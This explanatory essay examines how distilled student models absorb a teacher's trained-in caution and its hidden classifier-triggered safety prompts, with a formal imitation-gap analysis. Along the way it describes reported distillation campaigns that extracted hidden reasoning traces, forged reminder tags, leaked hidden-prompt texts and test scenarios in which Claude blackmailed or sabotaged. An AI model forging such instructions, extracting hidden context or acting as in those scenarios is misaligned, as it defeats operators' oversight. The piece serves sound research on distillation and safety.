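# What a student model copies from its teacher's runtime safety prompts and from its trained-in values

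## Safety in the weights, safety added at run time, and learning by imitation

Model distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of large models, and some use it to catch up with a competitor. When the teacher is a commercial chat model, its answers reflect both its training and the software that the company runs around it, which can change an answer in the middle of a conversation. The student learns from the combined result.

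Suppose someone asks a chat assistant which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, flags the message as possibly dangerous. The service then adds a line to the assistant's input, hidden from the user, telling it to be careful and to leave out quantities. The assistant names the products to keep apart, gives no amounts, and suggests opening a window. A reseller operating between the user and the company saves the question and answer and sells both to a third party that is training its own model.

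The buyer now has a question and a careful answer, but no record of why the answer is careful. A model with no added line could have written the same words if it had been trained to handle such questions this way. A student trained on many such pairs might become careful about household chemicals, about everything, or only about questions that would have triggered the classifier, even though it never had any contact with the classifier. It might pick up the phrasing of the hidden line, the purpose behind it, or just a habit of mentioning windows. Such resellers exist. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes proxy services that save users' exchanges without their knowledge and sell them to AI laboratories.

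### How safe behaviour gets into the weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets the weights by going through an enormous amount of text and, at each position, adjusting them to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. According to the UK government's guide *AI Insights: Generative AI* (2025), the output of such a model mimics the characteristics of its training data. So a model that has only been pretrained will continue a question about poisons the way similar text usually continues.

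Two further stages turn this into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-token training on example conversations in which the assistant responds the way they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The scores can come from people comparing answers, from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from a model that judges answers against written principles. Because scoring only requires recognising better answers, nobody has to write ideal ones.

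Developers can teach safe behaviour at either stage, by including good refusals among the examples or by giving harmful answers low scores. An early Anthropic post, *Claude’s Constitution*, explains that human feedback on outputs used to set a model's values implicitly, and that the company's Constitutional AI method replaced this with an explicit written list. The list has since grown into a long document. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses this document to write training material: conversations where the document might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. A new Claude model can therefore be trained partly on text from an earlier one, which is close to distillation.

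These stages produce trained-in values, meaning dispositions to act safely that are stored in the weights and appear without any added instruction. The newer document, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, generally favours judgment over fixed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. One reason it gives is that training a model on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where this does the person no good, might generalise to being the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If that is right, a student trained on many cautious answers about cleaning products could learn something much broader than caution about cleaning products, and not necessarily something good. However,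 Askell and Carlsmith present the claim about broad effects as Anthropic's current understanding and cite no experiment for it at that point.

### What a provider adds at run time

Runtime safety scaffolding is everything outside the weights that makes a deployed model safer. Its simplest part is the system prompt, text that comes before the conversation and that the model treats as instructions. In a consumer app, the provider writes the system prompt, which stays the same whatever the user asks. A business that reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, usually writes its own.

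Classifiers form another layer. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. The effect depends on what the service does when a classifier fires. The service can block the exchange by refusing the request or cutting off the answer. It can reroute the request to a different model. Or it can let the same model answer after adding an instruction to its context, which is all the text the model receives as input when it writes. Such an instruction, which the user doesn't see, is a triggered safety prompt. The line about quantities in the cleaning-products case is an example.

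Anthropic's most capable public model illustrates how much safety can depend on these layers. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. At the first release in June, Fable's safeguards sent requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The next version's classifiers will still block some harmless requests because Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin, according to its *System Card* (2026).

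As a result, a file of "Fable" answers from June may contain some that Opus wrote. According to Anthropic, the June safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, so in most sessions any caution in the answers came from the weights or from a standing system prompt. But that average covers all users, and a collector who sends security questions all day would presumably trigger the safeguards far more often.

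### Training on another model's answers

Imitation learning means training a student model to predict a teacher model's outputs. The trainer collects requests, saves the teacher's answer to each, and trains the student to predict each answer, token by token, from its request. This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples, except that a model writes the answers instead of a person. When the data are text, this is also commonly called distillation, but the original distillation method used more than text. According to the newsletter *Deep Learning With The Wolf*, the method Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formalised in 2015 assumed that the trainer could read the teacher's scores for every option, including those the teacher did not choose.

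Suppose that after the words "You should" the teacher assigns a 60% probability to "never", 30% to "not" and 10% to "avoid". A developer with full access can train the student towards all three probabilities at once, but an outsider sees only the word that the service sampled, perhaps "not". To estimate the probabilities, the outsider would have to send the same request many times, and the number of possible continuations grows with every later word.

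The UK government's guide *AI Insights: Model Distillation* (2026) lists other things a student can learn from: the teacher's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), later saved versions of the same model, and written reasoning. It says a student typically reaches 80% to 95% of the teacher's quality on a specific task. It warns that broad training data can lead to "shallow imitation", where the student sounds plausible on many subjects but is precise on none. It also says that a student of a biomedical teacher may inherit "safety filters tuned to that field". That would be a case of safety passing through distillation, but the guide gives no measurement of it.

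An outside collector usually lacks the hidden context as well, because the provider adds its instructions on its own servers and sends back only the answer. Companies also typically obscure the full reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. Claude, for example, returns a summary. The trace matters because the model writes it with any hidden instruction in its context and may well refer to that instruction.

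Anthropic has reported two ways around this barrier. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba attached a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Claude's responses also carried a coded reference to the raw reasoning, and Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. A saved record can therefore include the teacher's reasoning as well as the request and answer, so two students of the same teacher may have learned from quite different material.

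None of this secrecy applies when a company distils its own model. It has the weights, the probabilities and a log of every instruction its software inserted. It can keep those instructions in the student's training text or remove them. It can also drop every flagged conversation, repeat safety training on the finished student, and put the same classifiers around it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this authorised distillation, a term it also uses for distilling an openly released model whose licence permits it. Someone distilling an open model can read every probability, but gets only what the original developer put into the weights, because the developer's classifiers and triggered prompts stay on the developer's servers. An outsider distilling a rival's closed model collects answers shaped by both the weights and the scaffolding, and has no direct way to separate their effects.

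### The scale of the practice, and China's denial

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude in this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Even DeepSeek's total is far more than the 2,000 to 5,000 prompts the UK guide recommends for a student with a narrow job.

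Anthropic can count requests to its own servers, but it had to infer who sent them. It did so "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and in some cases tips from other firms, but did not publish the underlying records. It also had to infer what the laboratories did with the text. Some of the exchanges were not meant to provide answers for a student to imitate, since DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against a rubric to supply scores for reinforcement learning. The post's claim that copies made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards needs separate evidence.

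The dispute became one between governments in July, when US officials accused Moonshot of building its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling American ones. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal backing, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Some researchers outside the Chinese government also pointed to the lack of evidence at the time, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

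More detailed accusations followed in September. Anthropic named seven laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three companies. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and stated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The ministry again called the American accusations groundless, in a statement carried by the state news agency Xinhua in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American firms also use, and threatened countermeasures.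 The ministry did not mention Anthropic's February report or dispute a particular count in either of its statements.

The dispute limits what anyone can learn from released models. An odd phrase in a Kimi or Qwen answer is evidence about what students copy only to the extent that we know which model was the teacher. Experiments in which researchers train the student themselves avoid this problem.

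The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. Doing so would add another hidden runtime layer, this one aimed at the student. In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Those methods do not affect the exchanges that laboratories already hold.

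### Transfer and leak

A student model can copy behaviour that comes from its teacher's runtime safety prompts or from its teacher's trained-in values, and the two need different tests. Transfer means that the student shows the teacher's behaviour on inputs outside its training data. For example, caution has transferred if a student that learned from the teacher's cleaning-products answers also withholds quantities when someone asks about mixing pesticides in a shed. Reciting the saved answer to the saved question doesn't count, because the student could have memorised it. Caution that the student already had from its own developer's training doesn't count either, so a fair test needs a comparison model that never saw the teacher's answers.

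A leak occurs when wording or labels from the teacher's hidden context or training documents appear in a model's output. For example, a student's answer might mention a reminder to leave out quantities when nobody has sent one. A student can give careful answers without ever reproducing the instruction's wording, and it can also print the instruction's label above a careless answer. Leaks also need a more specific route, because the saved pair omits the hidden line and its wording has to reach the student some other way. For instance, the teacher may have repeated part of it in an answer, the collector may have obtained a reasoning trace that quoted it, or somebody may have posted the prompt online, where it ended up in the student's pretraining data.

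## Safety prompts switched on by a classifier

A triggered safety prompt is added after a request reaches the provider and before the model starts to write. Suppose a school technician asks a chat assistant for a program that controls every computer in a lab from one desk. The service assembles the model's input from the system prompt, any earlier messages and the new request. A classifier gives the request a score of 0.8 for the chance that it is an attempt to get malware, because software for controlling a machine remotely looks much the same whoever uses it. The score is above the provider's threshold of 0.7, so the service adds a stored instruction to the input, perhaps telling the model to explain the general approach but leave out code. The model answers with that instruction in its input, but any log on the technician's side keeps only the request and the answer.

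Let *x* be the conversation as the user sees it, *s* the system prompt, *r* the added instruction and *y* the answer. The service samples *y* from P(*y* | *s*, *x*) when the classifier doesn't fire, and from P(*y* | *s*, *r*, *x*) when it does. An outside log records only the pair (*x*, *y*) in both cases. If the technician had phrased the request slightly differently and it had scored 0.69, the answer might have included the code, and a saved file could contain both versions without showing why they differ.

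The instruction only affects what the model writes after the service adds it, so the trigger has to come from the request or an earlier part of the conversation. A classifier that monitors the answer as the model writes it can stop the answer, but it cannot steer the part already written.

### How this differs from fixed prompts, blocking and rerouting

A fixed system prompt can also contain safety instructions. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026 and published on Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, includes an instruction that if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should not give them precise numbers for diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. This instruction is present in every conversation that uses the prompt, including those about tax returns, and the model has to recognize when it applies. With a triggered prompt, a separate classifier detects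 when the instruction applies, and it is added only to those conversations.

There is some evidence that fixed instructions work. In Anthropic's tests on claude.ai, its consumer website, Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt, in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

Outsiders can read only some of this fixed text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, but chats with web search turned on use versions that it does not publish. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the Claude API. Other blocks of text vary by session without involving a safety classifier. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published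 prompt did not mention. The model gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to a series of blocks that the service adds depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own input can be wrong, but Claude's knowledge of the tool suggests that it was given more text than the published prompt.

Blocking and rerouting usually leave a visible trace. According to Anthropic, when the API blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, it returns a reason for the refusal and a category. After a reroute, Anthropic's apps name the model that answered, and the API response records the switch if the developer has turned rerouting on. Someone collecting responses as training data could use these labels to sort or drop the affected records. A triggered safety prompt usually leaves no such label, and the answer still comes from the model the user chose.

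### Response steering and Claude's reminders

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) describes this practice under the name response steering. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, the service can add instructions to Claude's system prompt. The classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, and several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic can also stop Claude from responding. The document is good evidence that the mechanism exists, since the company is describing its own product, but it doesn't include the wording of the instructions or how often the service adds them.

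The published prompt for Opus 4.7 is more specific. In it, Anthropic tells the model to expect occasional reminders and warnings, some triggered by a classifier and some by other conditions. Anthropic lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. It explains only the last, which it adds to the end of the person's message to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations.

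Because of that position, users can fake a reminder by typing text in official-looking tags at the end of their own messages. Anthropic addresses this in its prompt by telling the model that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions. The model should therefore be cautious about any tagged text in the user's turn that pushes it to act against its values. This rule presumably wouldn't catch a forged reminder asking for more caution, but few attackers would want to send one.

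Anthropic's published prompt contains the reminders' names but not their full texts. *Injection Attempts*, a page hosted on the documentation service Mintlify, provides texts based on what it describes as leaked prompts. The ethics_reminder on that page begins by saying that a classifier has flagged the message as potentially harmful, then lists types of content to avoid, from weapons to political influence. It also says that the message may be harmless, in which case Claude can proceed as normal, and asks Claude not to mention the reminder because the person won't see it.

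The cyber_warning is much stricter. It flags the request as a possible attempt to get a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. It tells the model to decline to provide the code even if the user claims a legitimate purpose, explain why, and suggest alternatives such as authorised security testing. This prompt would serve the school technician badly. The long_conversation_reminder is more about manners. It tells the model not to open with flattery, to limit emojis, and to evaluate the person's theories critically, although it also covers signs of mental health symptoms.

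These texts are weaker evidence than the published prompt. The names listed on the page match Anthropic's, but anyone could have copied them. People usually extract a hidden prompt by getting the model to repeat it, and models sometimes invent or paraphrase what they are asked to recite. If the texts are roughly right, though, the six reminders would affect a set of saved answers in quite different ways. The ethics_reminder would often have no visible effect, because the model may treat the message as harmless and answer normally. The cyber_warning would produce refusals, and the long_conversation_reminder would change the tone of answers on any subject. The request not to mention the reminder should also keep its wording out of most answers, although some students do repeat text of this kind.

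### A report about Gemini 3.1 Pro

There is less evidence that Google does something similar. In 2026 a developer complained on Google's AI developer forum in a post titled *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*. The developer wrote that with Gemini 3 Pro, the API blocked unsafe requests before the model ran, returned a safety code and charged nothing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the post, the service instead added a hidden safety prompt to the context. The model then reasoned in full and wrote a refusal in ordinary language, and the developer paid for all of it, including the hidden prompt's tokens.

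This account comes from a single developer, who did not quote the hidden prompt, give token counts, or explain how they knew the prompt was there. Google could have produced much the same refusals more simply, by removing the block and relying on the model's own training to refuse. The billed input tokens would help to distinguish these explanations. If a 20-token request was billed for 300 input tokens, and a harmless request of the same length was not, something must have been added to the first. Without such figures, the report shows that refusals can change from a visible code to ordinary prose between two versions of a model, but not whether a triggered prompt caused the change.

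Whatever caused the change, it matters to anyone collecting data, because a refusal in prose looks like any other answer and is harder to filter out than a safety code.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew the best-documented case. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, most of the model's new safeguards were visible. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place. This covered requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation.

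On page 13 of the system card, Anthropic described other safeguards, for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. In the passage, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They would limit Fable's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" rather than have it fall back to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

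Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, most obviously by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's internal activations while it runs, to push its output in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the service could switch on only for flagged requests. Only prompt modification puts words into the context, so the other two methods could make an answer worse without leaving text for a student model to pick up. Anthropic did not specify which methods it was using.

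Anthropic said the purpose was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. It expected little other change in behaviour, and the passage included an assurance that Claude "will still respond helpfully to user requests" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

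Developers objected within hours. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes training a custom model to rank search results for a small travel app, work that would have counted as AI research a few years ago. If Claude gave bad advice on it, Ready couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect. I think this objection matters most because it holds whether or not Anthropic's aim was good.

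Other critics also objected to the policy's aim. Goldman (2026) quoted several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, written for Fortune. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected the restriction to slow medical research that depends on AI.

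By 10 June, Anthropic had agreed to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance ..." a spokesperson told Fortune. In an explanation that Willison reproduced, the company's developer account said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. It announced that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison regretted that Anthropic kept the restriction itself.

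On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to match and recorded the change in its changelog. Willison, Ready and others had quoted the original wording at the time, and their quotations agree. The revised card also confirms that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase that measure. So at least some forms of this safeguard disrupted the model's reasoning as well as its final answers, and a collector who obtained reasoning traces could have captured that disruption.

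Few saved answers can have come from the hidden version. Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a later Claude system prompt quoted by Willison. The hidden version was therefore in public use for about three days, and it affected 3 requests in 10,000. The episode is strong evidence that a large provider built and launched a hidden safeguard of this kind, but student models are unlikely to have learned anything from it.

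### Why companies use them, and the trouble with false positives

One advantage of a safety prompt switched on by a classifier is that a company can change it as quickly as an ordinary system prompt. When Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and left the fix in training for future releases. Changing the classifier may take longer. To narrow Fable's biology classifier, Anthropic had to rewrite the rules that define what counts as dangerous, produce new training data from them, retrain the classifier and test it again. This took several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

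Adding an instruction is also cheap. The leaked ethics_reminder is about 200 words long, or perhaps 300 tokens, which costs 0.3 cents per flagged request at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. Blocking costs even less because the model never runs, and the Gemini developer complained that the user now paid for the difference. But unlike a block, an instruction can still let the model help a harmless user.

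When harmful requests are rare, a classifier can add most of its safety instructions to harmless ones. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the added instructions will go to harmless requests. If the instruction makes the model more guarded every time, most of the extra caution in a saved dataset will be in answers to harmless questions.

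Telling API users when an answer was written with an injected safety prompt would help with this. The Gemini developer suggested marking such answers with a field in the API response, which would also let a data collector separate them from the rest. The drawback, which Anthropic raised about visible safeguards, is that an attacker could reword a request until the mark disappeared.

Visible mistakes are also easier to correct. Fable's users could see every time a biology question went to a weaker model, and in August Anthropic reported that its revised classifier had cut those fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If a classifier adds a hidden instruction by mistake, the answer gets a little worse, and the user has little reason to report it.

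## What the training objective rewards a student for copying

A student trained on the careful answers about cleaning products could have learned four things: the behaviour (leaving out quantities), the trigger condition (a classifier score above the threshold), the wording of the hidden instruction, and the reason for that instruction (to avoid helping anyone make poisonous gas). A student can learn any of these without the others.

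### Tests for behaviour, trigger, wording and reason

To test whether a student has copied the behaviour, a researcher needs to train two students from the same starting model. One trains on answers the teacher wrote with the instruction, and the other on the same teacher's answers to the same requests without it. If the first student leaves out quantities more often on new requests, it has copied the behaviour. Caution from the teacher's own weights can't explain the difference, because both students learned from the same teacher. A comparison with a model that never saw the teacher's answers wouldn't rule that out. An outside collector can't run this test, because only the provider can switch the instruction off.

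Testing whether a student has learned the trigger requires pairs of requests that are equally dangerous but fall on either side of the classifier's threshold, such as two phrasings of the school technician's request that score 0.8 and 0.69. A student that has learned the trigger will be careful with the first phrasing but not the second. Comparing relevant prompts with unrelated control prompts, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does for students of secretly instructed teachers, shows only that a student has learned the topic.

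To test whether the student copied the instruction's wording, the researcher can search its outputs for distinctive phrases from the instruction and check that the comparison student doesn't produce them too. The student may also have memorized a sentence that it rarely outputs, in which case it should give the exact sentence a much higher probability than a paraphrase.

It is harder to test whether the student copied the reason for a behaviour, because the test needs a request where the reason and the behaviour call for different answers. Someone who asks how far to dilute bleach before wiping a worktop needs a quantity, and giving it makes an accident less likely. A student that copied only the behaviour will leave the quantity out. The test has to go beyond the training situation because several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour in a given setting, as *Goal Misgeneralization*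 (2022) points out. Asking the student why it was careful is less informative, since it may have learned to recite a reason without acting on it.

In a toy experiment reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths solutions that always put the final answer in a box. They wanted it to box every answer, but on other questions, such as requests for gift advice, it did so only 10.3% of the time. It had learned to treat a maths question as the trigger for boxing. When each training answer also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate on other questions rose to 94.5%. That sentence states a rule more than a reason. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxing also raised the rate, to 62.5%, which they could not explain, so some of the gain may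 not depend on what the sentence means.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides better evidence about reasons. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted similar temptations cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated transcripts with an extra instruction about ethics in the system prompt, and removed the instruction before training. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss its values openly when given the instruction.

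A third dataset worked just as well with far less text. Its conversations show Claude advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Claude never resists a temptation of its own in them, so the student couldn't have done well on the test just by copying that action. The team had turned off Claude's separate reasoning, so the explanations were in the visible answers. A student can therefore learn something like a reason from answers alone, if the answers state it.

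### What cross-entropy rewards

As before, *x* is the conversation as the user sees it, *r* is the added instruction and *y* is the answer. The standing system prompt is the same throughout, so it can be left out. Let *f*(*x*) be the fraction of times that the classifier fires when *x* comes in. If someone could send the same request many times, each answer would turn up with the average probability

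A(*y* | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *r*) + (1 − *f*(*x*)) · P(*y* | *x*).

The student gives each answer a probability Q(*y* | *x*), which cannot depend on *r* because the saved records don't contain it. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log Q(*y* | *x*) over the saved pairs. This is the objective that *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) gives for a student that receives only prompts and responses. The more probability the student gives to the answer that the teacher actually wrote, the smaller the loss. For a single request, the expected loss splits into two parts:

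expected loss = H(A) + KL(A ‖ Q).

H(A) is the entropy of the teacher's answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and the student can't change it. KL(A ‖ Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities, Q, are from the teacher's average probabilities, A. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives every answer the teacher's average probability over the hidden prompts that occur with that request.

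The same result appears in work on mathematical reasoning, where researchers show a worked solution to the teacher but not to the student. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, and Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, both prove that the best such student matches the average teacher. They also prove that if training compares the student with the teacher case by case, some loss remains however large the student is. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the answer and the hidden text, which measures how much the hidden text helps predict the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, calls the resulting problem the "imitation gap".

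Whether the student can learn the trigger depends on *f*(*x*). Suppose first that the classifier's only input is the conversation and that it always gives the same output for the same text. Then *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, and the ideal student behaves like the prompted teacher exactly where the classifier would fire, including by mistake. Hossain and colleagues make a similar point about their setting, where a capable student could in principle infer the hidden solution from the problem. Since Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, another language model could presumably learn to classify conversations in roughly the same way.

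The verdict may also depend on something the collector doesn't save, such as earlier flags on the account, or the provider might change the threshold halfway through the collection. In either case, identical requests sometimes come with the instruction and sometimes without it, so the ideal student learns a mixture of the teacher's responses under the two conditions.

A student that learns the mixture will be careful in some answers and relaxed in others, in about the teacher's proportions, rather than half careful in all of them. It writes one token at a time, and the tokens already written are evidence of whether the teacher had the instruction. If an answer opens with a refusal, the teacher probably had it, so the best continuation is close to what the prompted teacher would write.

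The same evidence can build up over a long conversation. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies learners that have less information than the expert they imitate. Under certain conditions, a learner that uses the history of an episode and trains on situations its own actions lead to can eventually match the expert's average performance. Methods that train only on the expert's records struggle, and someone who buys saved conversations has only those records.

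### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A collector saves 10,000 requests, of which 500 are sensitive. The classifier flags 80% of the sensitive requests and 1% of the others. With the added instruction, the teacher refuses 95% of sensitive requests and 60% of the others. Without it, the teacher refuses 40% of sensitive requests and 1% of the others.

| Requests | Number | Teacher refuses | Ideal student, if the request determines the verdict | Ideal student, if hidden account history determines it |
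|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, flagged | 400 | 95% | 95% | 84% |
| Sensitive, not flagged | 100 | 40% | 40% | 84% |
| Other, flagged | 95 | 60% | 60% | about 1.6% |
| Other, not flagged | 9,405 | 1% | 1% | about 1.6% |

The last column assumes that the student can tell sensitive requests from others but has no information about the verdict. The teacher refuses 380 of the 400 flagged sensitive requests and 40 of the 100 unflagged ones, for a total of 420 out of 500, or 84%. It refuses 57 of the 95 flagged non-sensitive requests and about 94 of the 9,405 unflagged ones, for a total of about 151 out of 9,500, or about 1.6%.

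Both students have the same overall refusal rate, so they score the same on a benchmark that reports only averages, but they differ on individual requests. When the classifier's verdict depends on the request, the student also copies the classifier's false alarms and refuses 60% of those 95 harmless requests. When the verdict depends on account history, the false alarms are spread across all harmless requests, so the student is slightly more likely to refuse each one than the teacher would be without the instruction.

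The imitation gap is easy to calculate here if each answer counts only as a refusal or a non-refusal. For a sensitive request, the average uncertainty about the outcome is 0.42 bits for someone who knows whether the instruction was present and 0.63 bits for someone who doesn't. Training can't remove this 0.21-bit difference for a student that can't see the trigger. Once the student has begun its answer, though, it has some evidence of whether the instruction was present, because the teacher had the instruction for 90% of its 420 refusals but only 25% of its 80 other answers.

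A company that distils its own model could leave the instruction in the student's input. The ideal student would then refuse 95% of sensitive requests when the instruction is present and 40% when it isn't. It would have learned to follow the instruction, and anyone who ran the student without the classifier would see it refuse 40% of those requests.

Now suppose the buyer deletes every refusal because refusals don't help teach the student to write code or solve problems. This leaves 80 sensitive requests and about 9,349 others, with a refusal rate of 0% in every row of the table. If the service had never added the instruction, 300 sensitive requests and 9,405 others would have remained, also with a refusal rate of 0%. The student's training target is therefore a 0% refusal rate whether the teacher refused 84% of sensitive requests, as it did with the instruction, or 40%, as it would have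 without it.

The number of remaining sensitive requests still differs, 80 versus 300. But training scores the student on predicting answers from requests, and does not reward it for learning that a topic is rare. The instruction could still have another effect if it made the 58 remaining answers that the teacher wrote with it more guarded.

### When the wording gets through

If a phrase from the hidden instruction never appears in the outputs, no training example directly rewards the student for writing it, so how often the phrase appears there matters a great deal.

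In the example, the teacher had the instruction in its context for 495 requests. Suppose it mentions the instruction in 1% of its answers to those requests and in half of the reasoning traces behind them. If a collector keeps only the answers, about 5 of the 10,000 training examples mention the instruction. Keeping the traces as well raises that to about 250, and then deleting the refusals along with their traces lowers it to about 29.

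A rate of one half for the traces is in line with some related measurements. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, told eight reasoning models to use placeholders instead of private details in their reasoning. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the traces still contained at least one private detail, and the figure was about half for most models. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information only in the reasoning. Summarising the trace doesn't necessarily remove such information. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini-Flash-2.5 almost never revealed passwords in its answers but often did in the reasoning summaries that its API returned.

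A model may quote a safety instruction more or less often than it quotes the personal data and passwords in these experiments, or it may follow the instruction without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning often leaves out a cue that the answer followed. In all 15 models tested, this happened more often when the cue came from a tool's output than when it came from the user's message. Anyone collecting traces would have to count how often they mention the safety instruction.

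Even a few hundred mentions could lead the student to memorize the text, because they would all repeat the same few sentences. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) links word-for-word recall to heavy duplication in the training data. This could be one way prompt text reaches the released models that appear to repeat it.

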